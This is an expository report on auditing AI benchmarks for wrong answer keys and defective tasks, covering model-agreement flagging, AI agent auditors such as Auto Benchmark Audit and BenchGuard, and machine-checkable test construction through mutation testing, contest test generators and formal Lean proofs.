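A question can be flagged when models agree on an answer that differs from its key. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the models agree on another answer for 80% of those 30 and 0.5% of the other 970, this flags 24 questions with wrong keys and about 5 with right ones. About 83% of the flagged questions would then have wrong keys.

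If the models share more mistakes and *f* rises to 5%, they still flag 24 wrong keys but also flag about 49 right ones, so only about 33% of flags are correct. Right keys far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rise in shared mistakes produces many false alarms.

Yue and Vance's results fit the formula with different numbers. At most six of more than 5,000 correct keys were contradicted by all twelve models, so *f* was only about 0.1%. Requiring all twelve to agree reduced false alarms but also cut *h* to about 40%, because one model matching the wrong key prevents a flag.

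How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of keys that are wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, about 26% of the questions had changes that could affect grading. At that rate, a flag that catches 80% of wrong keys (*h*) and mistakenly marks 5% of correct ones (*f*) would be right about 85% of the time. But *f* is likely to be much higher on such hard questions, and if it were 20%, the flag would be right only 58% of the time.

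### How much models' mistakes overlap

The two values of *f* in the example, 0.5% and 5%, are the results of two extreme assumptions about a pair of models. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and the other on 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of questions. If the better model errs only where the other does too, both are wrong on 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

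shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, the pair in the example would have a shared error rate of 2.1%, about four times the rate if their mistakes were independent. With *f* at 2.1%, a flag would be correct about 54% of the time.

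On multiple-choice questions, two wrong models also have to choose the same wrong option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) studied three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break any connection between the models' answers. If about 70% of the shared errors in the example lead to the same option, *f* is about 1.5% and a flag is correct a little over 60% of the time.

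Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 MMStar questions on which all the readable answers agreed on an option other than the one in the answer key. They describe these questions as candidates for review, not as errors, because the models' mistakes overlap.

Models' wrong answers can overlap more in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

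Choosing models from different companies helps only somewhat, because they can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. This is a problem for auditors, who rely most on strong models. When Gorbett and colleagues compared judgements read from models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because the models' own error rates mattered more. Replacing a model with a more accurate one would often help more than replacing it with an unrelated one.

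In audits of real answer keys, the value of a flag varies with the difficulty of the questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, at least eight of twelve models agreed on the same non-key answer to 94 questions that all twelve missed. For 59 of these (63%), an AI auditor found a fault and a second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, also rejected it. That rate is much lower than the 91% for MMLU, although the studies used different rules and judges.

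*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) shows why models agreeing on a particular wrong answer is better evidence of a faulty answer key than models merely failing the question. All 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, but the key was right for most of them. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which differed from the key, and six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

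Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking different models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight answers agreed, apparently all from one model. Between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a much harder one. These figures assume the benchmarks' keys are correct, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be right. Faulty keys probably don't explain most of the 79%, since a model that misunderstands a topic can easily repeat the same mistake eight times.

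### Errors that the pattern doesn't reveal

Mistakes that the models share with the author of the key stay hidden. Vendrow and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question also goes unnoticed if every model reads it the way the question's author did, so they treat their error counts as minimums. The AI auditor in *From Small to Large* examined 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly and found no faults. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of 60 could easily contain no faulty questions even if the error rate were 2% or 3%, and the auditor may share the other models' mistakes.

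Memorised keys can also hide errors. A model that has seen a wrong key in its training data may repeat the error, and a few such models are enough to break a unanimous vote or make the item look normal. Known errors can help expose this memorisation. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that their test had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel treat the result only as a reason to investigate, since a model can also agree with bad labels because it follows the same rule of thumb as the people who wrote them.

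The method is weakest on questions near the limit of models' ability. Land and Bikel's test flagged six questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark. They lacked the expertise to judge GPQA's answer keys, so they assumed the keys were right. They suggested that weak models had guessed while stronger ones had converged on a tempting wrong option. This produces the same pattern as a wrong key, so the models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

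Suppose only the best of twelve models can solve a problem, and the other eleven all apply the same unsuitable formula. If the key is right, the eleven agree on a different answer, and a majority rule wrongly flags the key. If whoever wrote the key used the same formula, the eleven are marked correct, and the only sign of the error is that the best model is marked wrong. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority was wrong and at least one model was right. Chandra and colleagues found the errors in TheoPhysEval by checking one strong model's answers, without requiring a consensus.

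## Using AI agents to audit evaluation items

An AI agent can read an evaluation item, look for contradictions between the prompt, the tests and the reference solution, and explain what it finds, whereas comparing models' answers can only show that an item looks suspicious. The agent can also do this before anyone has run a model on the benchmark. OpenAI used agents this way on SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI also used AI assistance in its review of FrontierMath. Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang, Bianchi and colleagues released in May 2026, applies the approach to 168 benchmarks.

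### How an agent audits one task

Auto Benchmark Audit uses two agents because every benchmark stores its tasks differently. The first downloads the benchmark and writes a program that extracts each task. For every task, it lists where to find the prompt, reference answer, tests and environment, and it writes a note explaining how grading works.

The second agent, Claude Opus 4.7, audits one task at a time and starts afresh for each. Its instructions require it to open each listed file before making claims about that file. It then applies a rubric based on imagining five competent developers in the field who receive only the prompt. The task is defective if most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, but a clear task is not defective just because it is very hard.

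One example of the agent's output concerns a Terminal-Bench 2 task in which the solver has to install Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and let other programs control the keyboard. QEMU offers several ways to do that. The prompt asks only for "appropriate interfaces", but the test sends its keystrokes through a connection at one particular file path.

| Part of the finding | Content for this task |
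|---|---|
| Category | Instruction (the alternatives are environment and evaluation) |
| Severity | Major |
| Evidence | The lines of the prompt that leave the interface open, and the test that fixes the path |
| Claim and consequence | A competent administrator has no basis for choosing that path, so a working setup can fail |
| Suggested fix | State the path in the prompt, or let the test accept any working interface |

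A solver with enough expertise can work around minor faults, but these can also cause false rejections, because some competent developers would interpret the task differently but reasonably and fail.

For questions with a stored answer, the agent often has to rely on its own knowledge. One item in MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, shows a painting and asks what kind of building it was made for. The stored answer is a royal palace. The agent recognised the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in the convent of San Marco in Florence and flagged the stored answer as wrong, and a human reviewer agreed.

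### Reading recorded attempts as well

The agent can work from the task alone, which Wang and colleagues call static mode. In trajectory mode it also reads the log of a model's attempt and the output of the tests. Some faults, such as a website that has changed since the benchmark's release, show up only when somebody runs the task.

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks in both static and trajectory mode. On average, trajectory mode flagged major faults in 8.5 percentage points more tasks than static mode, and minor faults in 2.4 points fewer. Static mode rated as major only about half of what trajectory mode did. But static mode needs no recorded attempts, so they used it to survey all 168 benchmarks.

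### Defect rates in 168 benchmarks

Some of the benchmarks came from the announcements of five recent models, and the rest from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The agent audited 34,285 tasks, usually sampling 100 to 500 from each large benchmark. It reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
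|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval and search | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |

In mathematics, about two-thirds of the major faults were in the question, which fits the earlier examples of missing conventions and conditions. In safety and alignment, about half the faults were in the grading.

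These averages combine benchmarks with very different fault rates. Within safety and alignment, the agent reported major faults in 6 of 200 tasks from SAGE-Eval and 197 of 200 from BenchmarkCards. When the agent flags almost every task in a benchmark, the likely cause is a fault in something the tasks share, such as a grading script, which the audit counts once per task. The first agent may also have misinterpreted how the benchmark works and pointed the second to the wrong files.

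### How many of the flags are right

Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings from static mode. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%, though with a sample this small, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. Of 30 minor findings, they fully agreed with 63% and at least partly agreed with 83%. All the reviewed findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them in medicine or safety, so nobody has checked the flags in those two fields, which had the highest rates.

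If 73% of the flags are right, the share of tasks with a real major fault falls from 25.7% to 18.8%. If 91% are right, it falls to 23.4%. Both figures slightly overstate the drop, because the agent reported an average of 1.6 major faults per flagged task, and a task is still defective if only one of them is real.

Missed defects have the opposite effect. To estimate how many the agent misses, Wang and colleagues used fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed for 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Four of those tasks needed only technical upkeep, such as more memory. In the other 18, Wang and colleagues identified 21 issues. The agent, in trajectory mode, had found 14 of them (67%), or 17 (81%) counting partial matches. It missed leftover files that let a solver cheat in one task, and a grader in another that checked that the database was unchanged although the prompt never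 forbade changing it.

The two corrections combine as follows:

real share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

| Precision | Recall | Real share of tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 100% | 19% |
| 91% | 100% | 23% |
| 73% | 67% | 28% |
| 91% | 81% | 29% |

If these figures are right, the errors roughly cancel and the original 25.7% is close to the true figure. But the recall estimate is based on 21 issues from one benchmark, and it comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that could read recorded attempts. The 25.7% comes from audits done without recorded attempts, which probably miss more issues.

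Static mode's results on four benchmarks that other people have audited support that suspicion.

| Benchmark | Major faults | Major or minor faults | Other audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27% | 41% | About 26% of questions changed in ways that could affect a grade |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12% | 31% | 27–34% broken |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4% | 11% | At least 16% faulty |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6% | 27% | 31% changed in version 2.1 |

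On Humanity's Last Exam, the rate of major faults matches the earlier estimate, though the two audits may not have picked the same questions. On the coding benchmarks, the rate is far lower than earlier estimates, partly because the agent rated as minor faults that other auditors consider disqualifying. Severity ratings can't explain the gap on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent flagged 57 tasks at either level. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 faulty tasks, so the agent missed at least 25 of them even if all its flags were correct. On coding benchmarks, the agent probably missed more defects than it wrongly flagged.

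Comparing the agent's findings with the maintainers' fixes understates its precision, because the maintainers had not tried to fix everything. Only 14 of the agent's 24 findings on those tasks (58%) fully matched a fix. The agent also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 findings on the seven most serious of these and found that 8 were fully correct.

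### BenchGuard, an audit in a single prompt

A static audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even cheaper tool, BenchGuard, first released in April 2026. It puts the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment into one long prompt. A model then checks whether the solution follows the instruction, whether the script measures what the instruction requires, whether the instruction omits anything essential, and whether the task can be done in the environment. BenchGuard then merges findings that a single fix would resolve and drops low-confidence ones.

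Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the instruction was to analyse a heart recording in one file, but the reference solution read a different file. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading script searched the list for names such as "Foscarnet".

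The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 10 of the 12 defects. This isn't a fair measure of recall, because the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audits and so excludes any defect that BenchGuard always misses.

BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks, fixing 24 issues. Several of BenchGuard's developers work at Phylo, the company that published the revised set, but Tu and colleagues report that the experts worked independently of the tool. The best single model found 13 of the 24 issues, and five models together found 20. At least three models agreed on only 11, so requiring a majority would discard nearly half of the correct findings.

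Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38, and the cheapest, Gemini 3.0 Flash, cost $0.53. Human time soon becomes the larger expense. The models reported 383 findings, of which 272 did not match, even partly, any issue the experts had recorded. Sorting these took just under an hour. Most were quibbles or disputes about defensible scientific choices, but 24 pointed to strong contradictions in five tasks. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that were never mentioned in the instruction. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not.

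Wang and colleagues compared Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard using the same model. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 BixBench issues and BenchGuard found 13. On ScienceAgentBench, both found 10 of 12. The differences are too small to show that an agent with tools does better than one careful prompt, at least when the whole task fits in the prompt.

Giving BenchGuard evidence from recorded attempts had mixed results. With the programs that agents had written for ScienceAgentBench, Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 defects, compared with 10 without them. With short summaries of attempts on BixBench, Opus 4.6 found 8 issues instead of 13, while Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 instead of 11. A summary may leave out the step that would expose a fault.

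### Settling disputes before scoring

Most audits come after companies have published their scores. In their work on research reports, Huang and colleagues made the audit part of scoring, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. Each claim in the benchmark has a label (supported, contradictory or inconclusive) and a written rationale.
2. A model, called the challenger, gives its own verdict on every claim.
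3. Wherever it disagrees with the label, it has to submit evidence.
4. An auditor, who may be an expert or a trusted AI agent, compares the two rationales and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger.
5. The benchmark's maintainers save the result as a new version and score the challenger against it.

Suppose a challenger agrees with 70 of 100 labels, and the auditor upholds 12 of its 30 challenges. The challenger scores 82, instead of the 70 it would get on an ordinary benchmark. With the stored rationale, the auditor can weigh one argument against another without researching the claim from scratch. The experts were much more accurate as auditors than when they had labelled claims alone.

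However, the auditor sees only disagreements, so a challenge can raise the challenger's score but never lower it, which is the same bias as in an audit of failures alone. As a safeguard, Huang and colleagues keep a log of changes and periodically test accuracy on hidden claims whose status they already know. They stop revising when accuracy on those claims levels off or the money for auditing runs out.

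They also tried an AI agent as the auditor and report that it successfully settled disputes raised by both weaker and stronger challengers. This removes most of the human labour, but it means that one AI system decides whether another was right.

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to provide "a consistent source of information on benchmark quality". It sorts benchmarks into three categories: verified, flawed and not enough information. The third category is useful because people can easily mistake a lack of reported defects for evidence that a benchmark is sound. Maintainers still need more detailed findings than an overall verdict to repair a benchmark. Epoch also builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, so it would be judging its own work if it reviewed that one.

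### Who checks the auditor?

If experts can't be trusted to write correct answer keys, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust a model to find the errors, or a person to judge the model's findings. Adding another reviewer raises the same question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for benchmarks. Measuring an auditor requires a set of tasks with known defects, but the experts who could build one are usually the people who wrote the benchmark, and the defects that matter most are those they overlooked.

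AI models are also used to measure how well AI auditors perform. Tu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash to decide which of the experts' 24 issues BenchGuard had found, and it counted 20. GPT-5.4 counted 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted 17. BenchGuard's recall is therefore between 71% and 83%, depending on the judge, although a manual check found no false matches among Gemini's 20.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues give most weight to what they call "fixes in the wild". The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 changed tasks because they thought the tasks were broken, and they had no stake in the auditor's results. An agent that hadn't seen those changes reported two-thirds of the same issues, which is hard to explain unless it can detect real defects. The agent also gave major ratings to pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, the two SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI singled out when it stopped using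 the benchmark. It gave these ratings without searching the web or the projects' histories.

This evidence is good but not perfectly independent. Gabor also had a language model audit Terminal-Bench 2, and if any of the maintainers' fixes began with an audit like that, they would be skewed towards the kinds of defect that models notice. The maintainers' changes also did not address one of the 21 issues, a test that downloads data from the internet. Without it, the agent found 13 of 20, or 65%. And the fixes can't reveal defects that neither the maintainers nor the agent noticed.

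The regress also stops whenever a finding is easy to verify. If an instruction names one file and the reference solution opens another, a person can confirm the mismatch in a minute without trusting BenchGuard, even though finding it among hundreds of tasks takes patience. Similarly, the students in Huang and colleagues' experiment missed many planted errors but recognised almost all of them once someone pointed them out.

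Disputes over interpretation are harder to settle this way. In one task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday computer work, an agent must list sources for 20 AI models, preferring official websites over code repositories. For one model, the grader accepts only a private user's copy of the code. Auto Benchmark Audit rated this as a major fault, since an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The human reviewer disagreed, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Auto Benchmark Audit's argument looks persuasive as they present it, so the reviewer may have been wrong and the 73% may be slightly too low.

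Another way to test an auditor is to measure how many known errors it detects. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) does this for papers that evaluate government policies. Early reasoning models detected about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models detected five in six, and in July one reached 99%. The paper's precision estimate comes from a different model, so we can't tell from it how many false alarms the July model raised. Known errors may also be easier to find than errors no expert has thought of. Still, the trend suggests that newer models would catch more than the ones that produced the 25.7%.

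### Does an auditor favour models like itself?

An agent that checks an answer key by solving the question may get the question wrong and flag a correct key. If related models make the same mistake, their scores rise when someone removes or "corrects" the item. This risk is greatest for factual questions, such as the one about the painting, where the agent relies mainly on its own knowledge. It is smaller when the agent finds a contradiction between two files.

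The recalculated Terminal-Bench 2 scores allow a rough check for favouritism, because several agent frameworks ran with models from different companies. The auditor was a Claude model, so favouritism should have helped Claude most. With the ForgeCode framework, removing every flagged task raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 6.4 points, GPT-5.4 by 5.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.5. With Terminus-KIRA, Claude gained 13.6 points and Gemini 12.7. Claude did not consistently gain more than the other models, but five results from one coding benchmark can't rule out a small bias, or a larger one on questions of fact.

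Models differ in which defects they report. On BixBench, only GPT-5.4 reported that an AI judge was tied too closely to one way of solving a task, and it did so seven times. The two Claude models reported 30 cases in which the grader ignored random variation between runs, while the other three models reported 6. The results of a single-model audit therefore depend on which defects that model tends to report. This is a good reason to use several models, even though each one adds findings for people to sort.

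### When an audit fails silently

Ordinary programming mistakes can also make an audit go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document such mistakes in a different kind of audit, which makes small changes to a benchmark's questions and measures how the scores respond. A model's score should stay the same when a question is reworded, but reversing the question's meaning may require a different answer. They applied the method to five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded every failure of their own software.

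In one case, their program changed how answer options were labelled, but the part that queried the model built its prompts separately and left out the change. The model received identical questions each time, so its answers appeared perfectly stable. In another, a program had to read how likely a model was to call a statement toxic or not toxic, but it received only the 50 most likely next words. On most items neither answer was among them, so the program defaulted to the more common category, and rewording again made no difference. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while repairing an earlier one, and they found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

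Their study is a single case, with 200 items per benchmark, and they draw no conclusion about whether any of the five benchmarks is valid. It also doesn't show how often AI agents that read tasks make comparable mistakes. But these agents could fail in the same way. If the first agent in Auto Benchmark Audit supplies the wrong test file, the second may report no defects, or report the same nonexistent defect 200 times.

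Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of each bug they found, the numbers it affected and how they fixed it. Auditors can also plant errors in a few sound tasks, as Huang and colleagues did to test their experts, and run those tasks through the whole system with the rest. If the agent misses the planted errors, its failure to flag other tasks is weak evidence that they are sound.

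## Building answers and tests that can be checked by machine

An audit finds a faulty item after someone has paid to write it, and often after companies have published scores on it. Benchmark builders can catch many of the same faults by running programs on each item as they write it. These checks cost little to repeat whenever the item changes.

### Four checks for a coding task

Before anyone reviews a coding task, its builder can run four checks.

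| Check | What a failure usually reveals |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passes every test | A broken environment, or tests that contradict the reference |
| An empty submission fails | Tests that reward doing nothing |
| Repeated runs give the same verdict | Tests that depend on timing, chance or an outside website |
| Several independently written correct solutions pass | Tests that enforce choices the prompt leaves open |

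Every SWE-bench item has a test that fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch. Running τ-bench with an empty submission would have exposed the tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

It can take many runs to find an unreliable test. If a test fails at random once in 50 runs, ten runs have only an 18% chance of exposing it, and 100 runs have about an 87% chance. With 20 such tests in a task, a correct patch would fail on a third of runs.

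Only the last of the four checks looks directly for false rejections of other people's solutions. Suppose a task's tests reject 30% of the correct solutions that competent developers might write. The builder would have a 70% chance of missing the fault with one independent solution, but only a 17% chance with five. The solutions must be independent because five patches from the same model may all treat an unspecified detail the same way, which would make them little better than one. Someone also has to confirm, without relying on the tests, that each solution is correct, so this check takes the most work.

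### Mutation testing

Mutation testing estimates how many wrong solutions the tests would catch, which none of these checks measures. It makes one small change at a time to the reference solution and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant.

Take a shop that charges $5 for delivery, but delivers free to members and on orders of $50 or more. All amounts are in whole dollars.

```python
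def delivery(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The tests check for a result of 0 on a non-member's $80 order, 5 on a non-member's $20 order and 0 on a member's $20 order.

| Mutant | Do the three tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Replace `or` with `and` | Yes |
| Delete `member or` | Yes |
| Return 1 instead of 0 | Yes |
| Return 6 instead of 5 | Yes |
| Replace `>= 50` with `> 50` | No |
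| Replace `>= 50` with `>= 49` | No |
| Replace `>= 50` with `> 49` | No |

No test could catch the last mutant, because in whole dollars "more than 49" and "at least 50" mean the same thing. Excluding that mutant, the tests catch four of six, a score of 67%. The two survivors show which tests are missing. Adding a test with a non-member's order of $50 catches `> 50` and raises the score to 83%, and adding one with an order of $49 catches `>= 49` and raises it to 100%.

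A high mutation score can also come from tests that are too strict. In the earlier example of ranking players, a mutant that reverses the order of tied players is still correct, but a test that accepts only one exact list will fail it, raising the mutation score. The builder therefore has to identify which mutants break a requirement, because only those should fail.

Mutants, which are small edits to correct code, differ from the mistakes that solvers make, such as misunderstanding the problem or choosing a slow method. In the EvalPlus experiments, mutants were less effective for identifying useful tests than other models' wrong solutions. Mutants are most useful when nobody has attempted the task yet.

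*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers interactive contest problems, which are awkward to test. In these problems, the submitted program exchanges messages with a judging program, called an interactor. It might have to find a secret number from replies of "higher" and "lower". AutoCode has a language model write three interactors and a set of mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with small changes, such as swapping < and ≤. It gives preference to interactors that accept the reference solution, and among those picks the one that rejects the most mutants.

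### A pipeline for contest problems

Programming contests have the most developed methods for producing tests automatically. Consider a problem that lists some tasks and says which depend on which. The entrant's program must print an order in which every task comes after the tasks it depends on. Testing such a program takes three other programs:

- A generator writes inputs, here lists of tasks and dependencies.
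- A validator rejects illegal inputs, such as a list in which two tasks depend on each other.
- A checker reads the input and the entrant's output and decides whether the output is valid.

When a problem has many correct answers, a checker, which is a program that tests whether an output is valid, replaces the answer key. For example, if a program must put ten tasks in order and no task depends on another, all 3,628,800 orders are correct, and a grader that compared the output with one stored order would reject almost every correct program. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset, HardTests, needed more than a plain comparison of text.

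Language models now write all three programs. Asking a model to write a generator works better than asking it for inputs, because it can't print a network with a million points but can easily write code that does. The generator also has to produce the cases that defeat slow programs. One problem in HARDTESTGEN gives a tree, a network that branches out from a root, and asks for the total distance from every point to the root. A naive program walks the whole path from each point to the root. With 100,000 points in a randomly grown tree, the paths average about a dozen steps, so the program needs around a million steps and finishes quickly. If the points form a single chain, it needs five billion. Random inputs will essentially never include that chain, so the model has to write code that builds it deliberately. HARDTESTGEN has the model describe several flawed solutions and then write generators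 that would make each one fail. Tests that catch slow programs matter especially for evaluating models, because 30% of the wrong programs that models wrote were too slow, compared with 15% of those that people wrote.

The validator can be wrong too. CodeContests+ tests it on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which should be legal. This exposes a validator that rejects too much, but there is no automatic check for one that fails to enforce a rule. AutoCode has the model write 10 legal inputs and 30 that are almost legal, then keeps whichever of three validators classifies the most inputs correctly. That should catch more missing rules, although a model that has misread a rule may get the examples wrong in the same way. People also make such mistakes. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest had an invalid test.

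AutoCode selects its checker similarly, using outputs that look plausible but may contain mistakes. *Solvita* (2026) prompts a model to write a checker that verifies the output independently instead of comparing it with a reference. Shi and colleagues have a model attack the checker, then add each output the checker misjudged to the instructions for its next version.

When a problem has one correct output per input, the pipeline still has to find that output. HARDTESTGEN runs up to eight human-written programs that contest sites had accepted, and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Generating the tests cost $0.23 per problem with GPT-4o. A newly invented problem has no accepted programs, so AutoCode has a model write a second solution that tries every possibility, which is too slow for large inputs but unlikely to be wrong. Rejecting problems on which the two solutions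 disagreed raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

### How accurate are the generated tests?

Contest sites have judged millions of programs, and researchers can use these verdicts to measure both error rates. Zhou and colleagues took 7,538 problems that appear in four earlier datasets. For each problem, they ran 13 programs that the contest site had accepted and 13 that it had rejected.

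| Tests | Agreement with official verdicts | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five sets of tests reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones. Adding tests would make this worse, and a smaller set of valid tests can be better than a larger set of doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. CodeContests+, which averages 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more of these problems than CodeContests, which averages 101.

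*AutoCode* also reports 98.7% agreement, which its abstract compares with less than 81% for earlier methods, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 98.7% is for 720 recent problems, where GPT-5 wrote the tests instead of o3 and language models wrote the submissions. The fair comparison is 91.1% for *AutoCode* against 81.0%, which is still a large gain because it halves the number of wrong verdicts. Even on the 720 recent problems, the tests misjudged at least one of 33 submissions for 14% of the problems.

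Results also depend on who runs the evaluation. HardTests reported that its tests rejected about 7% of correct human programs, while AutoCode reported 25.8% for HardTests. The two experiments used different problems and programs, so both figures may be right, but each team's tests did best in that team's own comparison.

Even accurate tests can leave many wrong programs among those they accept. If a model truly solves a share *a* of problems, and α and β are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, then:

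share of accepted programs that are correct = *a*(1 − β) / (*a*(1 − β) + (1 − *a*)α)

AutoCode's tests accept 3.7% of wrong programs and reject 14.1% of correct ones. At those rates, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time if the model solves half the problems, but only 55% of the time if it solves 5%. The HardTests results show the same pattern. Programs by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that passed the tests were correct 95% of the time on the easiest problems and 56% of the time on the hardest.

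These measurements use the contest site's verdict as the truth, although entrants sometimes break programs that a site has accepted. They also require a large pool of judged programs, which a new software task doesn't have. The task's builder can start a pool with mutants, the independent solutions from the fourth check, and old models' attempts, but a person has to label the models' attempts.

### Questions built from their answers

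An author can choose an answer first and then write a question to fit it. OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching, works this way. An author picks something specific, such as a research paper, and describes it through facts that are easy to confirm but hard to search for. The author knows that the answer fits the question without searching for it.

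This doesn't guarantee that nothing else fits. Suppose an author starts from one of 500,000 films and gives three clues, each true of one film in 50. The expected number of other films that match all three is

500,000 × (1/50)³ = 4.

A fourth clue of the same kind lowers this to 0.08, which leaves about an 8% chance that at least one other film fits. The calculation assumes that the clues are unrelated. If one clue is that the dialogue is in Icelandic, a second clue that the film was shot in Iceland excludes very few additional films. To be certain that no other film fits, the author would have to check every film, which this method was meant to avoid.

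A math question can also have more correct answers than its author intended. An author who wants the answer 3 might ask for a number *x* such that *x*² − 8*x* + 15 = 0, but 5 also works. Sometimes a theorem rules out other answers. If the author multiplies two large primes and asks for the prime factors, no other pair of primes gives the same product. Otherwise, the safest approach is to grade with a program that substitutes any proposed *x* into the equation and accepts both 3 and 5. Checking whether an unexpected film fits four clues takes research, so a grader for that kind of question usually compares the response with the stored answer and rejects any other film, even one that fits.

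### Formal proof as ground truth

Some benchmarks of unsolved mathematical problems also rely on checkers. The solution to each problem is an object, such as a graph or a formula, that is hard to find but easy to test. FrontierMath: Open Problems works this way, and Epoch AI adds a solution to its main results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the drawbacks of this format. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. A program may accept a formula because it matches a known value to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not a proof. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems from Open Problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. If the object doesn't exist, no model can solve the problem, and Epoch estimates that 10–40% of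 the problems in Open Problems are unsolvable.

FrontierMath Erdős requires formal proofs instead. It contains 68 conjectures, from 65 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose these from 652 that were still open. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A model must submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Lean's proof checker, the kernel, checks each submission, so the benchmark needs no reference solution.

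Some questions had to be restated as claims that can be proved or disproved. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, though the answer may depend on which axioms of set theory they adopt. The benchmark therefore has three conjectures, one for each value.

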